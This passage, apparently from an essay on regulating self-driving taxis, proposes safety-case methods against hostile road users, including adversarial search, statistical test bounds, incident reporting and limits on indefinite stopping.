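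After every update, the company should first replay its library of earlier attacks, which takes few resources, and then run a fresh search. Regulation 155 already works somewhat like this for cybersecurity. Manufacturers must keep their risk assessments current, test their protections before approval, continue monitoring after sale and report at least once a year that the protections still work. They must also notify the authority of modifications that affect cybersecurity. Lawmakers could apply the same duties to the driving policy without inventing a new procedure.

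#### Limits on standing still

Most people who write safety requirements concentrate on what a car must not hit. Celik and colleagues give an illustrative rule for crossings in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

G (p → F s).

G means "always" and F means "eventually", so the rule requires that whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing (p), the car eventually stops before it (s). The rule sets no deadline for stopping. It also never requires the car to move again, so a robotaxi permanently parked before the crossing would satisfy it.

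A companion rule could require the car to leave:

G (G≤T c → F≤T m).

Here c means that the way is clear, m means that the car is moving, and T is a time limit, such as ten seconds. If the way stays clear for T seconds, the car has to start moving within that time. The rule applies only if the way *stays* clear, because otherwise someone could make a careful car break it by stepping in and out of the road. For that kind of blockade, the company can compare the car's total delay with the reference driver's.

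The safety case should also state how many simultaneous stops the company can handle, and the company should test its staff with that number. If each employee can release 12 cars an hour, as in the earlier example, a team of 20 would need about 50 minutes to free 200 cars that a protest had stopped at the same time.

#### Passengers under attack

Doug Fulop's self-driving car stayed still for six minutes while a man beside it threatened to kill the passengers. There was no collision, so a safety case that covered only collisions would count the trip as a success. To cover passengers' safety from such threats, it would also need to specify who can see through the car's cameras, how quickly they can do so, and what they may order the car to do.

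The scope of ISO 21448 includes remote assistance that can influence a vehicle's decisions and lead to safety hazards, so a company's rule forbidding staff to move a car may belong in the safety assessment. The company could test the rule on a closed site, with actors playing both attackers and people who only want to warn the passengers.

#### Reports that mention intent

A regulator can learn about hostile road users only if companies report them. Under Regulation 155, manufacturers must report new cyberattacks and keep data that allow an investigation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed wording for the new rules on driverless vehicles, under which a company would report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the small computers that run parts of a vehicle. A person who repeatedly tricks cars into braking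 does not threaten a control unit, so a company might never report them under that wording.

Safety reports could rate intent as likely, possible or unlikely, and give the reason. They should also cover long blockades and needless hard braking that end without contact, and link events that involve the same person or vehicle. Failed attempts are worth recording too, because they are needed to work out how often attacks succeed. Companies will sometimes suspect innocent people, so they should leave names and number plates out of the public version.

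### One claim and its evidence

A safety case might claim that *on a motorway, a car that drives legally and stays in the next lane cannot make the robotaxi brake more than 2 m/s² harder than the reference driver in over 1% of attempts.* This claim covers only the drifting car, and a full safety case would contain many like it.

The company first turns "drives lawfully" into limits on speed, acceleration and position, as Song and colleagues did. It then measures the reference driver by putting attentive people in a driving simulator and recording how hard they brake when the neighbouring car drifts. If they typically brake at 1 m/s², the robotaxi fails the test when it brakes at more than 3 m/s².

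An adversary trains against the frozen release version, starting sometimes from scratch and sometimes from earlier attacks. The company sets the amount of computing in advance so that nobody can stop the search as soon as the results look good. If the second half of the search is still finding stronger attacks, the search was too short.

The ten most effective drifts go into a separate test on roads and in traffic that the search never used. For a single drift, 300 attempts without a failure would put the 95% upper bound at 1%. To have 95% confidence in all ten together, the company can allow each a 0.5% chance of a misleading result, which requires

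−ln(0.005) / 0.01 ≈ 530

clean attempts per drift, or 5,300 in total. A simulator can run these quickly. If the car fails often enough to break the claim, the company has to change the software and test it on new roads, since reusing the old ones would turn the test into training.

These numbers cover only the ten drifts that the search found. To estimate what the search misses, engineers can make 20 copies of the software, plant a weakness in each, such as a prediction step that overreacts to one pattern of movement, and give the copies to the search team without explanation. A team that finds 19 of the 20 weaknesses can make a fairly convincing claim about the real version, but if it finds only three, its failure to find flaws in the real version means very little. The general-purpose tool that found none of Apollo's and Autoware's planning flaws in 24 hours would have done badly in such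 a test, and its users would have known not to take the lack of findings as evidence of safety.

Next, the company repeats a few drifts on a closed track with a second, computer-controlled car, and compares the braking with the simulator's prediction. The UN requirement for credible virtual tests should help here. If the real car brakes at 5 m/s² where the simulated one braked at 2, the 5,300 simulated attempts lose most of their value.

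Finally, the company tests real lane changes, because a robotaxi that ignored neighbouring cars would pass every earlier test. When a car really is moving over, the robotaxi must begin to make room at least as early as the reference driver does.

Outsiders do not need to see all of this. Under Regulation 155, manufacturers can give the authority sensitive material in confidence or keep it available for inspection. A company could publish the claim, the attacker's limits and the overall results, and let the authority examine the successful drifts in private.

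### Human drivers, the police and the limits of searching

People can exploit human drivers too. Fraudsters have long staged crashes by braking suddenly in front of them, yet nobody requires a safety case from a taxi driver. The comparison with a reference driver already allows for much of this, because a trick that defeats a competent human is not an avoidable failure. But a trick that works on one human driver may fail on the next, and a fraudster cannot rehearse on a copy of the victim. With robotaxis, an attacker may be able to rehearse on an identical car and then use the same trick on many others. The company, however, can repair every car at once, which is not possible with human drivers.

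A robotaxi may also be easier to exploit than a human driver and still injure fewer people overall. Keeping such a car off the road until it could resist every attack would be a mistake. But before an attack becomes popular, the company needs to know how often it would succeed, because the safety benefit could shrink quickly afterwards.

Some people would leave the problem to the police. There is a good case for this with blockades, because the person has to be there, the cameras record them, and a fine would probably deter many. But Denver prosecutors hesitated for months over a man whom Waymo had connected to about 30 incidents, and an arrest afterwards would have done little to help Fulop during his six minutes.

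Policing works much less well against driving that breaks no law. Song and colleagues designed their attacks so that the attacker could deny any bad intent. They also cite a real case in which a Tesla's Autopilot steered off the road as another vehicle passed on the left, and the Tesla's driver had to intervene. They describe the other driver as possibly aggressive or inconsiderate, but not obviously malicious. If someone did the same thing deliberately, a police officer who saw it would have little to charge them with. Although hacking a car is already a crime in many places, governments that apply Regulation 155 still require manufacturers to protect their vehicles against it.

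The most serious objection is that no finite search can prove that a weakness does not exist. This is true, but a company can at least estimate how much it has missed. Let two teams search separately. If the first finds 12 kinds of attack, the second finds 10, and 8 are the same, a standard estimate of the total is

12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

If two teams search the same driving system for attacks, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many attacks exist. The estimate is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the number of attacks that both found. If one team finds 10 attacks and the other finds 12, and 8 are the same, the estimate is 15. Together they have found 14, so perhaps one remains. If only 2 are the same, the estimate rises to 60, of which they have found 20. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every attack is equally easy to find.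 Neither assumption is quite true, and attacks that are hard for both teams to find will make the estimate too low.

For some claims, the company can replace much of the search with a limit in the software. Suppose the planner may never brake at more than 2 m/s² in response to a neighbouring car that is still inside its own lane. If the car measures the lane correctly and the code enforces the limit, no drift can cause harder braking, including drifts that nobody has thought of. However, the limit also restricts braking before a real lane change. If the car has 1.5 seconds' warning before the neighbour crosses the line, braking at 2 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² leaves it 4.5 metres further forward and 6 m/s faster at the crossing. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often real lane changes are abrupt enough for the difference to cause a crash, which the company can measure in ordinary traffic.
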